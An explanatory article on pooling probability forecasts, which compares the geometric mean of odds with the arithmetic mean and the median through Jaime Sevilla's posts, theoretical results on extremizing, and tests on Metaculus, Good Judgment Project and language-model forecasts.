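# Pooling forecasts by the geometric mean of odds, and its effect on AI risk estimates

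## What the geometric mean of odds is and why Sevilla recommended it

Forecast aggregation, or opinion pooling, means combining several people's probabilities for an event into a single probability. It is needed when a decision depends on an uncertain event and the people who have studied the event disagree. For example, a health ministry might consult ten epidemiologists about the chance of a pandemic in order to set a single budget. Ideally the ten would compare their reasons until their estimates converged, but often they don't have time, and somebody has to combine the estimates with a formula.

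People usually pool forecasts by taking the plain average. In September 2021 Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who works on forecasting and AI, argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that the default should be the geometric mean of odds. His earlier post, *Aggregating forecasts*, describes workshops he ran where colleagues came up with different estimates and could not talk through all the differences. The two formulas give nearly the same answer for many sets of forecasts, but the answers can differ by a factor of five or more when some of the forecasts are very small, as some tend to be for rare catastrophes.

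### Odds, log odds and the pooling rules

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not:

o = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1:1, 10% to 1:9, and 90% to 9:1. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at 50%, negative below it and positive above it; 10% and 90% have log odds of −2.2 and +2.2. Log odds also have no lower bound. Probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% have log odds of −4.6, −6.9 and −9.2, which are evenly spaced, while the probabilities themselves all lie between 0 and 1%. Evidence is also additive on this scale. If a fact is twice as likely to be observed when the event is going to happen as when it isn't, observing it adds ln 2 to anyone's log odds, whatever their starting probability.

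Suppose n forecasters give probabilities p₁ to pₙ, with odds o₁ to oₙ. The arithmetic mean is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The median is the middle forecast once they are in order, or the average of the middle two when n is even. For the geometric mean of odds, multiply the odds together and take the n-th root:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

and then convert the result back into a probability. This amounts to averaging the log odds.

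The geometric mean of probabilities gives the same result as the geometric mean of odds if the pooled chances of the event happening and not happening are rescaled to sum to 100%. Sevilla's earlier post left out the rescaling and so compared the two as rival methods. A commenter, UnexpectedValues, corrected him with an example in which Alice forecasts an 80% chance of rain and Bob 99%, or odds of 4:1 and 99:1. The geometric mean of the odds gives a 95.2% chance of rain and a 4.8% chance of no rain. The geometric mean of the probabilities gives 89.0% for rain and 4.5% for no rain, which sum to only 93.5%. Dividing 89.0% by that sum gives 95.2%.

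Later sections use two scores to judge the rules, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The scores differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens, a forecaster who said 0.1% does barely worse on the Brier score than one who said 1% (0.998 against 0.980), but clearly worse on the log score (6.9 against 4.6).

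### Four estimates of nuclear war

Sevilla's first example came from Luisa Rodriguez of Rethink Priorities (2019), who had collected four estimates of the yearly chance of a nuclear war.

| Where the estimate comes from | Yearly probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical base rate: one wartime use in 74 years | 1.40% | 1:70 | −4.25 |
| Lugar survey of experts: 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years | 2.21% | 1:44 | −3.79 |
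| 2008 expert survey: a nuclear war killing at least a million people by 2100 | 0.39% | 1:255 | −5.54 |
| Good Judgment Inc. superforecasters: 1% chance of a fatal nuclear attack by a state before 2021 | 0.40% | 1:249 | −5.52 |

The probabilities sum to 4.40%, so their arithmetic mean is 1.10%, the figure Rodriguez reported. The log odds average −4.78, which corresponds to odds of about 1:118, or a probability of 0.84%. The median, halfway between 0.40% and 1.40%, is 0.90%.

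The two means differ by about a quarter of a percentage point, or a factor of 1.3 in odds. Sevilla thought this difference would hardly matter in a cost-benefit calculation, where expected value is proportional to the probability, but would matter more if someone used the pooled figure as a starting point for further updating. That distinction is weaker than it looks, because odds and probabilities are nearly equal at around 1%, so switching from the higher mean to the lower also reduces the expected loss from nuclear war by about a quarter.

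Still, the effect in this example is small, and Rodriguez explains in a footnote that she used the simple average for lack of time and that formal Bayesian updating would have been better. The four estimates also don't quite answer the same question (an attack that kills at least one person is a much lower bar than a war that kills a million), and that mismatch could easily change the result by more than a factor of 1.3.

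### The outsider and the insider

Sevilla's argument relies more on a case with two forecasters. An outsider, who is reasonably uncertain, gives an event a 10% chance, while an insider with privileged information thinks it very unlikely. The question is whether it matters if the insider's figure is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

Under the arithmetic mean, the pooled probability is 5.05% if the insider says 0.1% and 5.005% if the insider says 0.01%. Nearly all of that is half of the outsider's 10%, so even an insider forecast of 1 in a billion would barely change the result. Under the geometric mean of odds, the outsider's 1:9 and the insider's 1:999 combine to about 1:95, a probability of 1.04%. With the insider at 1:9,999, the result is about 1:300, or 0.33%. The arithmetic mean is therefore about five times as high as the geometric mean of odds in the first case and fifteen times as high in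 the second.

The arithmetic mean depends on differences in probability, so it barely changes when one forecaster moves from 0.1% to 0.01%, a difference of 0.09 percentage points. The geometric mean of odds depends on ratios. If one of n forecasters divides their odds by ten, the pooled odds fall by a factor of 10^(1/n), whether that forecaster started at 1:9 or at 1:9,000. That factor is 3.2 with two forecasters and 1.26 with ten. The drawback of this sensitivity is that a single forecast of exactly zero makes the pooled probability zero, whatever the other forecasters believe.

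Whether the sensitivity is desirable depends on where the small probability came from. Sevilla granted that one might not want it when forecasts are noisy, or when a cautious decision-maker prefers to defer to the most uncertain expert, but he considered such situations uncommon and somewhat contrived. His example also assumes that the insider knows more, which neither formula takes into account. Anyone who knew that would give the insider extra weight under either rule. Sevilla answered that the example works just as well with two equally informed experts, because discarding the information in the extreme forecast still seems bad. That answer rests on an intuition, and many people have the opposite one.

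### When the choice matters

To see how far apart the two means usually are, Sevilla drew 100,000 random sets of ten forecasts, with log odds following a normal distribution, and pooled each set both ways. When the individual forecasts mostly lay between 10% and 90%, the gap was typically 0 to 3 percentage points. When they ran from 0.7% to 99.2%, it was 0 to 18 points. (All of these ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so some sets fell outside them.)

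These figures probably understate the gap for questions about unlikely events. Ranges like 10% to 90% are centred on 50%, so high and low forecasts largely cancel under both rules. Forecasts that are all on one side of 50% don't. For example, forecasts of 10% and 50% pool to 30% by the arithmetic mean and 25% by the geometric mean of odds, a gap of 5 points even though both are within the supposedly safe range. Percentage points are also the wrong unit for rare events. In the insider example, the gap between the two answers can never exceed about 5 points, but the ratio between them has no limit.

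### How firmly Sevilla held the view

Sevilla's September 2021 post gave three arguments for the geometric mean of odds. He put most weight on a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues, in which it predicted geopolitical events better than the arithmetic mean or the median. He also cited external Bayesianity, the property that pooling and then updating on shared evidence gives the same answer as updating and then pooling. He gave this less weight than the empirical result because the arithmetic mean also has attractive theoretical properties and it is unclear which ones should count. His third argument was the geometric mean's sensitivity to extreme forecasts. His impression was that most researchers who had looked into the matter preferred the geometric mean of odds, but he acknowledged that he had only one study with direct empirical evidence for it.

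Readers objected that the recommendation was too broad, and a month later Sevilla responded with *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* (2021). It keeps the geometric mean of odds as the default and adds a flowchart of exceptions.

The most important exception concerns models whose assumptions exclude one another. Suppose a forecaster estimates when transformative AI will arrive on the assumption that it will come from transformer-like methods (the kind of neural network behind today's language models), and then again on the assumption that it will come from emulated minds. If A and B are the only two possibilities and cannot both be true, probability theory fixes the answer:

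P(event) = P(A) × P(event, given A) + P(B) × P(event, given B)

This is a weighted arithmetic mean. In the insider example, if 10% and 0.1% are two people's overall judgements, Sevilla's default gives 1.04%. If they are the answers under two equally likely assumptions, the right figure is 5.05%, and using the geometric mean of odds is a mistake. You can't tell from the numbers alone which case applies.

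Real cases fall in between. One reader pointed out that models can be more or less exclusive, and that a person's considered judgement is itself a kind of model. Sevilla speculated in reply that the choice depends on how much the forecasters' information differs. He thought the arithmetic mean suits neat, mutually exclusive models, while the geometric mean of odds suits people who blend information from independent sources. When asked about extinction risk estimates that came from fitting different probability distributions to the same data and spanned many orders of magnitude, he chose the arithmetic mean. He took the spread as a sign that the possibility of a fat tail dominated the uncertainty, but the reader still preferred the median.

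Sevilla recommends excluding badly calibrated outliers if possible and taking the geometric mean of the rest, though he admits that he doesn't know how to detect them reliably. If they can't be excluded, he recommends a pooling method that resists outliers, such as the median. For a community with a record of underconfidence, he suggests extremizing, which means multiplying the pooled forecast's distance from some starting point, in log odds, by a factor above 1. He would choose the factor based on what would have worked on the community's past questions.

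Sevilla has since withdrawn one of the exceptions, which was to use the raw geometric mean of probabilities when forecasters are biased towards "yes". Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, tended to have this bias, and the raw mean had scored slightly better there than the geometric mean of odds. The raw mean is lower because it leaves out the rescaling that makes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" sum to 100%. For forecasts of 1% and 30%, it gives 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 6.2%. But the raw mean of the complements, 99% and 70%, is 83%, which implies a 17% chance of the event instead of 5.5%. Sevilla called the method a hack even when he recommended it, and he stopped endorsing it after he reran the test and found that the advantage had gone.

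*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* also says that the weights given to different forecasters seem to matter much more than the pooling formula, and that none of the standard rules gives consistent results across time periods. Converting the four nuclear estimates into ten-year probabilities, pooling those and converting back gives an arithmetic mean of 1.07% a year instead of 1.10%, and a geometric mean of odds of 0.85% instead of 0.84%. The differences are small here, but they show that these formulas are heuristics. Sevilla warned readers against applying his corrections blindly and choosing whichever result they liked best.

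In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (December 2021), Sevilla changed his recommendation. He now tentatively favored extremizing the average log odds by default, using a factor that approaches 1.73 as the number of forecasters grows. He took the factor from a theoretical result by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, but did not consider the question settled. For rare events, this is a bigger change than the one he had proposed in September. On the nuclear estimates, extremizing away from 50% by a factor of 1.5 lowers the pooled probability from 0.84% to about 0.08%, while extremizing away from a base rate of 1% by the same factor lowers it only to 0.76%. Sevilla offered both kinds of starting point, but was more hesitant about the historical base rate.

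In January 2023 Epoch AI, the research organisation Sevilla directs, applied the scheme, without the extremizing, to forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive. It combined five quantitative models by an arithmetic mean, weighted by the staff's confidence in each model's assumptions, and five sets of human judgements by a weighted geometric mean of odds. The choice of mean made little difference for the judgements, which gave probabilities of 40% to 63% for arrival by 2050. With Epoch's weights, both means give 57%.

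## What theory says for and against the rule

The best-known theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds is external Bayesianity. A group that pools this way gets the same result whether it pools before or after updating on shared evidence, as long as its members agree on how strong the evidence is. The idea goes back to RAND's *Externally Bayesian Groups* (1964), in which Albert Madansky proposed that a rational group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single person who updates probabilities by Bayes' rule.

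### Updating on shared evidence

Suppose two forecasters give an event 10% and 50%. Both then see evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. This multiplies each forecaster's odds by four, so the first forecaster's odds go from 1:9 to 4:9 (30.8%) and the second's go from 1:1 to 4:1 (80%).

| Rule | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
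| Geometric mean of odds | 25%, then 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Arithmetic mean | 30%, then 63.2% | 55.4% |

The geometric mean of odds gives the same answer whether pooling comes before or after updating on the evidence, because the evidence adds ln 4 to each forecaster's log odds and therefore to their average. With the arithmetic mean, the two orders give answers almost eight percentage points apart.

In *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984), Genest proved that under certain regularity conditions, the only rules with this property are weighted versions of the geometric mean. The weights can be any non-negative numbers that sum to one, so a rule that puts all the weight on the group's least informed member is also externally Bayesian. The property therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy.

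Alex Mennen, a critic of the rule, told Sevilla that the property is undesirable in a rule that always weights forecasters equally. If the forecasters disagreed about how likely the evidence was, its arrival should change how much we trust each of them. Say the evidence has a probability of 0.8 if the event is going to happen and 0.2 if it isn't. The forecaster at 10% gave the evidence a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, and the forecaster at 50% gave it 0.50. Weighting them in proportion to these figures gives 34% and 66%, and the weighted arithmetic mean of their updated forecasts, 30.8% and 80%, is 63.2%, the same as the arithmetic mean gave when the group pooled first. The geometric mean of odds loses its consistency under the same reweighting, giving 65.4% instead of 57.1%.

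Each rule is consistent under its own way of handling the weights. Mennen's way is right if the two forecasters are like rival hypotheses, one of which is true, because the new weights are then the updated probabilities of those hypotheses. But people who take a plain average rarely track how well each forecaster predicted each piece of news, and without that record to adjust the weights, the arithmetic mean depends on whether they pool or update first.

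### Outcomes that must sum to 100%

Mennen's own post, *Average probabilities, not log odds* (2021), starts from a different problem. Exactly one of A, B and C will happen. The first expert gives them 50%, 25% and 25%, the second gives 25%, 50% and 25%, and the third gives 25%, 25% and 50%. For each outcome the odds are 1:1, 1:3 and 1:3 in some order, so the geometric mean of odds gives each one 32.5%. These sum to 97.4% instead of 100%. The arithmetic mean gives each outcome a third.

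One reader replied that you can rescale the three numbers to sum to 100%, which also gives a third each. Mennen answered that the probability of A then depends on which other questions somebody asked. It is 32.5% if the experts consider only A, and 33.3% if they also consider B and C. Splitting "not A" into smaller outcomes can only raise the pooled probability of A. Anyone who can predict which way their probability will move should have moved it already, so the extra questions can't provide evidence about A.

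The effect can be much larger than in Mennen's example. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, define the rule only relative to a chosen partition, which is a list of outcomes of which exactly one will happen. The rule takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results to sum to 100%. Suppose two forecasters both give A 10%, but one gives B 89% and C 1% while the other gives B 1% and C 89%. The pooled probability of A is 10% if the list is just "A" and "not A", but 34.6% if the list is A, B and C, though both forecasters gave it 10%.

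This is part of a general trade-off. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) cites a 1980 theorem by János Aczél and Carl Wagner about questions with more than two outcomes. By that theorem, the arithmetic mean is the only kind of rule that keeps a unanimous forecast unchanged and makes an event's pooled probability depend only on the probabilities the experts gave to that event. The arithmetic mean isn't externally Bayesian, so with three or more outcomes, a rule that keeps unanimous forecasts unchanged can't both be externally Bayesian and pool each event separately. This conflict doesn't arise within a single yes/no question, but someone still has to decide that yes and no are the right categories.

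### What the forecasters know

The arithmetic mean is exactly right on what we can call the mixture view, where one expert has taken all the available information into account and the others add nothing, but you have no idea which expert is the good one. The probability of the event is then the average of the forecasts, weighted by your probability that each expert is the one to trust. In a reply to critics, Sevilla restated his distinction between exclusive models and overall judgements in terms of hedgehogs and foxes. He recommended the arithmetic mean for hedgehogs, who reason from one set of assumptions, and the geometric mean of odds for foxes, who have already weighed several, but he said he was much less confident about the foxes.

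His doubts seem justified, because the arithmetic mean can also be right when no single forecaster is. Suppose you toss a coin 100 times and see 10 heads, while a colleague tosses it another 100 times and sees 50. You put the chance of heads on the next toss at about 10%, and your colleague puts it at 50%. Together you have seen 60 heads in 200 tosses, so the answer should be about 30%, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds gives 25%. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that the arithmetic mean is approximately right whenever the two samples are large and of equal size.

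The result changes if the two of you pool your whole probability distributions over the coin's bias. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, one person sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30. The arithmetic mean of their distributions has two peaks, near 30% and 70%, although the combined data point to 50%. Geometric pooling gives a single peak at 50%, but it is too wide. It is the distribution they would have after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, although together they saw 100 heads in 200.

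Sometimes neither mean is close to the right probability. Mennen gives the case of two experts who both start at 50%, collect independent evidence, and both end up at 25%. Each has found evidence that favours "no" by 3:1. Their combined evidence favours "no" by 9:1, so the probability should be 10%, but both means give 25%. If the experts had started at 10% and each moved up to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. The correct pooled probability therefore depends on where the forecasters started as well as on their final forecasts.

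Some cases also favour the geometric mean of odds. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who all watch the same stream of evidence but stop at different, random times. The experts who watch longest know the most and tend to make the most extreme forecasts, so a rule that responds more to extreme forecasts does better. Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and by more when the evidence was more volatile. Mennen at first disputed the set-up but later accepted it, and elsewhere withdrew an earlier description of the rule as "senseless".

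However, an extreme forecast can come from ignorance. Mennen imagines two experts forecasting the exact sequence of the next 20 tosses of a coin. One gives every sequence the same probability, about one in a million. The other gives one particular sequence 10%. The second expert seems to know something, while the first expert's tiny probability is what you would say if you knew nothing. The geometric mean of odds gives the second expert's sequence 0.03%, against 5% for the arithmetic mean. This weakens Sevilla's insider example, where the person with the smallest number also had the best information.

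### Matching the pooling rule to the score

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) compared the rules without assuming anything about what the forecasters know. They considered proper scoring rules, such as the Brier and log scores, under which forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they really believe. On yes/no questions, every continuous proper scoring rule has a matching pooling rule. The Brier score matches the arithmetic mean, and the log score matches the geometric mean of odds.

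Suppose you know nothing about a subject and plan to copy an expert chosen at random. You could do better by reporting a pooled forecast instead. The "matching" pooling rule maximizes the improvement you are guaranteed whatever the outcome. Neyman illustrated this with forecasts of 10% and 50%. The table adds each pooled forecast's score under the other's scoring rule (lower is better).

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event doesn't | Log, event happens | Log, event doesn't |
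|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random expert, on average | 0.530 | 0.130 | 1.498 | 0.399 |
| 30% (arithmetic mean) | 0.490 | 0.090 | 1.204 | 0.357 |
| 25% (geometric mean of odds) | 0.563 | 0.063 | 1.386 | 0.288 |

On the Brier score, a forecast of 30% improves on the random expert by 0.04 whether or not the event happens, while 25% does worse than the random expert if it happens. On the log score, 25% improves on the random expert by about 0.11 either way. A forecast of 30% also improves on the random expert either way, but by only 0.04 if the event doesn't happen.

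A forecast of p has a Brier score of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The second minus the first is 2p − 1. For the log score, the same difference is ln(p / (1 − p)), the log odds. To improve on the experts' average score by the same amount whether or not the event happens, the pooled forecast must have a difference equal to the average of the experts' differences. This means averaging the probabilities for the Brier score and the log odds for the log score. Any other forecast does better on one outcome and worse on the other, which reduces the guaranteed improvement.

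The theorem takes the forecasts as given and would hold even if both experts forecast badly, so it doesn't show whether 25% or 30% is closer to the truth. Copying a random expert is also a weak standard to beat. Neyman expected the geometric mean of odds to do better under both scores in practice, and he didn't conclude that people should pick the pooling rule that matches their score. He concluded that the choice of score and the choice of pooling rule both reflect how much you care about the difference between small probabilities. If you think 0.01% and 1% are importantly different, you have a reason to use both the log score and the geometric mean of odds, which pools 1% with 50% to give about 9%, and 0.01% with 50% to give about 1%. If both small probabilities round to zero for your purposes, you may as well use the arithmetic mean.

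In the same paper, Neyman and Roughgarden also show that, with matched rules, a simple algorithm can learn from a run of resolved questions how much weight to give each expert, and that its average score approaches that of the best fixed weights. This guarantee covers bounded scores such as Brier, but not the log score, which has no upper limit.

### Why no rule always works

The philosopher Toby Ord gave Sevilla an example in which every kind of average fails. Three players, A, B and C, each get one card from a shuffled Jack, Queen and King, and the highest card wins. A and B look at their own cards, and each privately tells you that C has a 50% chance of winning. If either of them held the King, that player would have said 0%. C must therefore have the King and a 100% chance of winning, but any average of the two forecasts is 50%.

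You can work this out only because you know the rules of the game, and sometimes even that isn't enough. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) describe two experts who each see a different toss of a fair coin and forecast whether the two tosses differ. Each expert says 50% whatever they see, so their forecasts give no information about the answer, even though their two observations together determine it.

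In all these cases, the experts' information is worth more together than separately. In Ord's game, an uninformed forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.222. Seeing A's card reduces this by 0.056, and then seeing B's card reduces it by 0.167. Neyman and Roughgarden wanted to exclude such cases by requiring diminishing returns. The obvious version of this requirement, that each expert's information be worth less the more you already have, is too weak, because they found an artificial case that meets it and in which no rule can do better than picking an expert at random.

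They therefore used a stricter condition called projective substitutes. Suppose one group of experts predicts what a second group would believe if its members shared everything they knew. For any two such groups, revealing one more expert's information to both must never increase the first group's expected squared error. This seems plausible for people who mostly read the same news, but you can't check it from a list of forecasts.

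### How far to extremize

Under this condition, Neyman and Roughgarden proved guarantees for pooled forecasts. They measure how much a pooled forecast reduces squared error compared with reporting the prior, which is the expectation before anyone had special information. They divide this by the reduction that would be possible with all the experts' information combined. With k experts, picking one at random guarantees 1/k of that full reduction. Averaging guarantees about 1.866/k when k is large, and no method that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 2/k − 1/k².

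If you do know the prior, you can do better by extremizing, that is, by moving the average further away from it:

pooled forecast = prior + d × (average − prior)

The factor that gives their guarantee is

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1)

which rises towards the square root of 3, or about 1.73, as k grows. The guaranteed fraction is then about 2.598/k.

| Experts | Random expert | Average | Extremized average | Factor d |
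|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.760 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.336 | 0.412 | 1.53 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.248 | 0.314 | 1.58 |

These worst-case guarantees are weak. With seven experts, even the extremized average is only guaranteed to achieve about a third of the possible improvement.

The case for extremizing is easiest to see with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely. Two experts each see one toss, and each sees heads. Each puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds, but someone who had seen both tosses would say three-quarters. The average of the experts' forecasts is too close to the starting point of one-half because neither expert knows about the other's toss. If both had watched the same toss, two-thirds would be right and extremizing would be a mistake. The factor d is a compromise for someone who doesn't know how much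 the experts' information overlaps.

Sevilla took d from this theorem but applied it to log odds:

pooled log odds = b + d × (average log odds − b)

where b is the log odds of the starting point. This step is his own, as he acknowledged. The theorem is about arithmetic averages of expected values, judged by squared error. A probability is itself an expected value (of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not), so the theorem does apply to probabilities, but what it supports there is an extremized arithmetic mean. Nothing in it favours log odds.

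When Sevilla showed Neyman a draft, Neyman was unsure whether the guaranteed fraction was the right thing to maximize and what the prior log odds should mean in this setting. He thought people should ultimately choose the factor by testing it on data. He also suspected that a fixed factor isn't ideal, because experts who agree closely probably share most of their information, so there is less reason to extremize.

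Extremizing also undermines Sevilla's earlier argument from external Bayesianity. With the same forecasts of 10% and 50%, a factor of 1.5 and a starting point of 50%, pooling and extremizing before applying the 4:1 evidence gives 43.5%. If the forecasters update on that evidence first, the result is 60.6%, because extremizing magnifies evidence that both of them already have. Moving the starting point along with the shared evidence fixes this, but it requires knowing which evidence the forecasters share, and a fixed 50% or a historical base rate won't work.

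The same problem arises when forecasters see each other's forecasts. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that a pooling rule that recovers all the evidence in one round counts the early evidence again if the group pools a second time. In their example, two people who have seen one head in four tosses end up with the opinions they would have after seeing two heads in six tosses.

More recent work gives more direct support for averaging log odds. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, studied two experts whose information is independent given a hidden state that determines how likely the event is. Their rule adds the experts' log odds and multiplies the sum by 0.585. Multiplying by 0.5 would give the plain geometric mean of odds, so the rule extremizes that mean away from 50% by a factor of 1.17, much less than the 1.73 that Sevilla's formula approaches for large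 groups. In the worst case, the rule's expected squared error is 0.0255 higher than that of someone who knows everything both experts know. The arithmetic mean's worst-case figure is 0.0625, and no rule can get below 0.0234.

This advantage is real and concerns probabilities directly, but it depends on the independence assumption. Chen and colleagues show that without any restriction on the experts' information, no rule has a better worst case than ignoring the experts and always forecasting 50%. Squared error is also a poor guide for rare events. If an event's probability given full information is 0.1% and a pooling rule gives 5%, the squared difference is only 0.0024, less than a tenth of the worst-case figure for their rule, even though the pooled probability is fifty times too high.

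## How the pooling rules score on resolved questions

Theory doesn't show that either rule is better in general, so researchers also compare them by pooling forecasts on resolved questions and scoring the results. In the larger tests with human forecasters, the geometric mean of odds or a close variant has scored slightly better than the arithmetic mean. With language models, neither rule consistently scores better. Very little of the evidence concerns forecasts below 1%.

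### Language models as forecasters

The largest recent comparison is by Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. They used ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects AI models' forecasts before the questions resolve, and sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups whose members had all answered the same 1,000 or more questions. In each group, they pooled the forecasts of weaker models in pairs and compared each pair with the model that had the best Brier score. They then repeated the test on nine groups with more than 4,000 shared questions each.

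| Rule | Matches or beats best model (1,121 pairs) | Matches or beats both members (1,121 pairs) | Matches or beats best model (97 pairs, 4,000+ questions) | Matches or beats both members (97 pairs, 4,000+ questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 6.2% | 65.7% | 12.4% | 73.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.6% | 61.5% | 7.2% | 51.5% |
| Arithmetic mean, learned weights | 28.1% | 95.7% | 67.0% | 100% |
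| Geometric mean of odds, learned weights | 7.5% | 91.2% | 15.5% | 100% |

With equal weights, the two rules perform similarly on the 1,121 pairs. The arithmetic mean matches the best model slightly more often, while the geometric mean of odds more often comes within 5% of the best model's score (33% of pairs against 31%). On the longer question sets, the arithmetic mean is ahead on all three measures. However, the same models appear in many pairs, so the pairs provide much less evidence than 1,121 independent comparisons would. Peng and colleagues also didn't report log scores, on which the geometric mean of odds should have its best chance of beating the arithmetic mean.

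Learning the weights from other questions improved scores far more than switching rules. It helped the arithmetic mean most, probably because the learned weights can lower all the forecasts rather than because averaging probabilities is better. The weights don't have to sum to one, and for the best pairs on the longer question sets they sum to between 0.66 and 0.79. If they sum to 0.7, two forecasts of 50% pool to 35%. Lowering forecasts this way improves the score if the models' probabilities tend to be too high. The learned geometric mean of odds can't make the same correction, because weights that sum to less than one pull a unanimous forecast towards 50% rather than towards zero.

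The simple rules also scored about the same in smaller tests. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) pooled repeated attempts by one AI system at 400 ForecastBench questions and found that averaging log odds did slightly better than averaging probabilities. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), Rohan Alur and colleagues pooled ten AI forecasts per question and found that the median and a trimmed mean did about as well as the plain average.

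The choice of models may matter more than the pooling rule. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, so adding another similar model helps little. The best pools in the paper combined accurate models that made different mistakes.

Another problem with tests on old questions is that a language model may have learned the answers in training. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) found that the apparent gap between frontier models and smaller ones shrank from 35.8% to 8.9% on questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. ForecastBench largely avoids this problem by collecting forecasts before the questions resolve.

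### Human forecasters

The most detailed evidence on human forecasters comes from the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of them in geopolitical tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, pooled four years of these forecasts in several ways. They tested the probit average, which is closely related to the geometric mean of odds, but not the geometric mean of odds itself. The probit average converts each probability to a point on a normal curve, averages the points and converts the result back to a probability. For the insider example of 10% and 0.1%, it gives 1.4%, compared with 1.04% for the geometric mean of odds and 5.05% for the arithmetic mean.

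Among untrained people working alone, the arithmetic mean improved on the typical forecaster's Brier score by about 0.05. Cancelling random errors improved the score by 0.07, but the mean lost 0.02 of that, partly because it was biased towards 50%. The bias arises because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so random errors on average push forecasts near 0 up and forecasts near 1 down. The probit average removed nearly all of this bias and was the best of the simple averages, ahead of the median and a trimmed mean. Its lead over the others was largest when the forecasters had worked separately. Satopää and colleagues estimated these effects with a statistical model that uses the probit scale, which may favour the probit average a little.

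Sevilla had relied on an earlier study of geopolitical forecasts, *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), in which more than 1,300 forecasters predicted 69 events. An extremized geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score, and the plain version beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. Sevilla later complained that the researchers had fitted the extremizing factor to the data in hindsight, which gave the extremized version an unfair advantage. The plain version has no factor to fit, so its win over the arithmetic mean is more convincing, although 69 questions is a small sample.

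In an older experiment by David Seaver (1978), eleven groups of four people gave probabilities for 100 general-knowledge questions, and the two means performed similarly. The individual probabilities were between 5% and 95%, a range in which the two means usually give similar answers, so this result isn't strong evidence against either.

The median also has some support. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared it with the arithmetic mean, using the first thirty forecasts on each tournament question, and the median generally had the better Brier score. The test did not include the geometric mean of odds.

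### The Metaculus test

Simon M, a reader of Sevilla's September 2021 post, ran a larger comparison, scoring the rules on 847 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. The median question had 78 forecasters. He pooled the forecasts once with equal weights and once with Metaculus's weights, which favour recent forecasts.

| Rule | Brier, recency-weighted | Log, recency-weighted | Brier, unweighted | Log, unweighted |
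|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The geometric mean of odds scored best of these three on both measures, with or without weights. But adding recency weights mattered more than the choice of rule. Switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds improved the recency-weighted log score by 0.022, while adding recency weights to the geometric mean of odds improved it by 0.039. The arithmetic mean with recency weights also beat the geometric mean of odds without them. Metaculus's own prediction, which also accounts for forecasters' track records, did better still (0.110 and 0.359). However, it was available for only 722 of the questions, and Simon M noted that it had since been underperforming.

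Simon M gave no error bars. Every rule pooled the same forecasts on the same questions, so even a small difference between the rules could be reliable if it were consistent from question to question. The averages alone don't show whether it was.

### Is the advantage just a correction for underconfidence?

Mennen suggested that averaging log odds scored better than averaging probabilities because it gives more extreme forecasts, and the crowds in these tests were underconfident. On this account, any rule that made their forecasts more extreme would have scored better. He expected the advantage to disappear if the two rules were each extremized by their best factor.

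Mennen's premise isn't always true. Forecasts of 90%, 90% and 2% have an arithmetic mean of 61%, while pooling them by the geometric mean of odds gives 54%, which is closer to 50%. But when all the forecasts are on the same side of 50%, the geometric mean of odds is at least as extreme as the arithmetic mean, so his explanation could still account for much of the difference.

Sevilla tried extremizing factors from 1 to 3 on both rules. With the best factor for each, the Brier scores were identical, but averaging log odds still had the better log score. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, he published a similar comparison on 899 questions and tested the factor he had taken from Neyman and Roughgarden's theorem. All the scores below use recency weights.

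| Rule | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Arithmetic mean, best factor (1.60) | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean of odds, best factor (1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
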